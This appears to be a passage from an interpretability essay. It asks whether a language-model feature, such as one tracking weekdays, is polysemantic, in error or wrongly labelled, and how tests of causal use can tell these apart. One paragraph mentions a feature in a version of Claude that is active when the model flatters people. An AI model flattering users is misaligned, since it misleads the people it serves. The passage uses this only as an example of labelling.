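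### Two meanings, an error or a wrong label?

Researchers call a neuron or feature polysemantic when it seems to represent several unrelated things. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that a feature with only one meaning could look polysemantic because the network is sometimes wrong.

Suppose the weekday feature points to Tuesday in 150 of 160 texts about American elections, which are usually on Tuesdays, and in 34 of 40 texts about British general elections, which are usually on Thursdays. None of the texts names a day. A researcher who looked only at what activates the feature might label it "Tuesday, and also elections".

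*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic only if its activation is large for both concepts and changing that activation affects behaviour associated with both. We can apply the same test to the feature. If removing the Tuesday state from an election text also makes words such as "ballot" less likely, the feature has two roles. If only the model's answers about the day change, the feature represents the day, and labelling it "elections" would have hidden its errors in the 34 British texts.

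The opposite mistake is to call every mismatch an error. Suppose the feature points to Sunday in 90 of 100 texts about Christmas Day, although Christmas falls on a Wednesday in those texts. If later computation uses this part of the circle only to predict that shops will be shut and people will be at home, its predictions are correct and "day off" would be a better label. The sentences used for fitting couldn't have distinguished the two labels if every Sunday in them was also a day off. Prompting the model to name the next day would help. If the Sunday state causes it to output "Monday", at least some of the mismatches are real errors.

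According to another comment on the dialogue, the label is at fault in the case of the cow. If we had called the vector "looks like a horse", it would have been right about the cow at night. That is sometimes the better label, but relabeling this way can remove any error, since "looks like Tuesday to this model" is true whenever the Tuesday state occurs. A new label should therefore predict something the old one doesn't, such as how the feature will respond to new inputs or how the model will use it.

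Some labels are wrong because they describe the model's behaviour, not what the feature represents. Chalmers discusses a feature in a version of Claude that researchers labelled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. A model can flatter someone without a concept of flattery, so the feature may reflect the model's behaviour without representing anything as sycophantic. If so, activity in the feature during a plain factual answer might be odd but not false.

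The reading tool can also be at fault. As a further comment points out, a sparse autoencoder's "cat" feature might be active for a raccoon even though the network's own cat detector isn't fooled. Or the detector might be fooled and later layers might correct the error. If the tool indicates Tuesday and the model confidently answers "Thursday", researchers should check for both possibilities before saying that the model as a whole is wrong.

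### Where the analogy weakens

A ring attractor keeps its state when input stops, so we can treat a drifted bump as a continuing estimate of the heading. A feedforward pass, in which activity moves through the layers once, always computes its state from some input, even a black image or random tokens. If random tokens produce a Friday reading, that reading isn't left over from an earlier input about Friday. So we have less reason than with the ring attractor to assume that the state still has its usual target, and more need to test whether the model applies it to anything.

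Language models are more like the head-direction system when they write long answers, because the words they produce become part of their input. If a model wrongly writes "Tuesday" early on, the mistake can affect every later sentence until something corrects it, much as a heading offset lasts until a landmark returns. Recurrent networks, such as the heading network that Krishna and colleagues ran on noise, are even more similar.

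Training also differs from natural selection, but that needn't prevent a network from representing things. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that it would be hard to attribute any content to language models under theories based only on evolution. They prefer Shea's view that functions can also arise through learning and design. On that view, the weekday feature could have the function of representing days because using it that way improved the model's predictions during training.

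Training is easier to use as evidence than the history of the rat's head-direction system, because researchers can often inspect the data and the objective, while most of that history is lost. But the objective scores the model's output, not the weekday feature. One comment on the dialogue argues that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components that each respond to a mix of unrelated things, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, provided it combined enough of them in the right way. Natural selection similarly acts on whole animals, so this alone doesn't distinguish the model from the rat. However, head-direction cells appear in many species, which suggests that they do something useful, and we lack that evidence for a direction found with a probe in one model.

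Chance correlations are also a bigger problem for features. Landau and Keren cite a mathematical result that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and properties grows with model size. Among millions of directions, some will match the days of the week by chance in any modest sample of text. The tests of use therefore matter more for a feature than for a circuit that biologists have already traced.

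A model's training can also have several stages with different objectives. Harding notes that it isn't clear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as giving a state its function. Suppose a user shows the model ten sentences in a code where "Monday" means Thursday, and the model follows the code. If the feature still points to Monday, it is wrong about the day by the standard of the original training but may be right by the standard of the examples in the prompt. The procedure would have to be repeated with coded sentences as the normal inputs.
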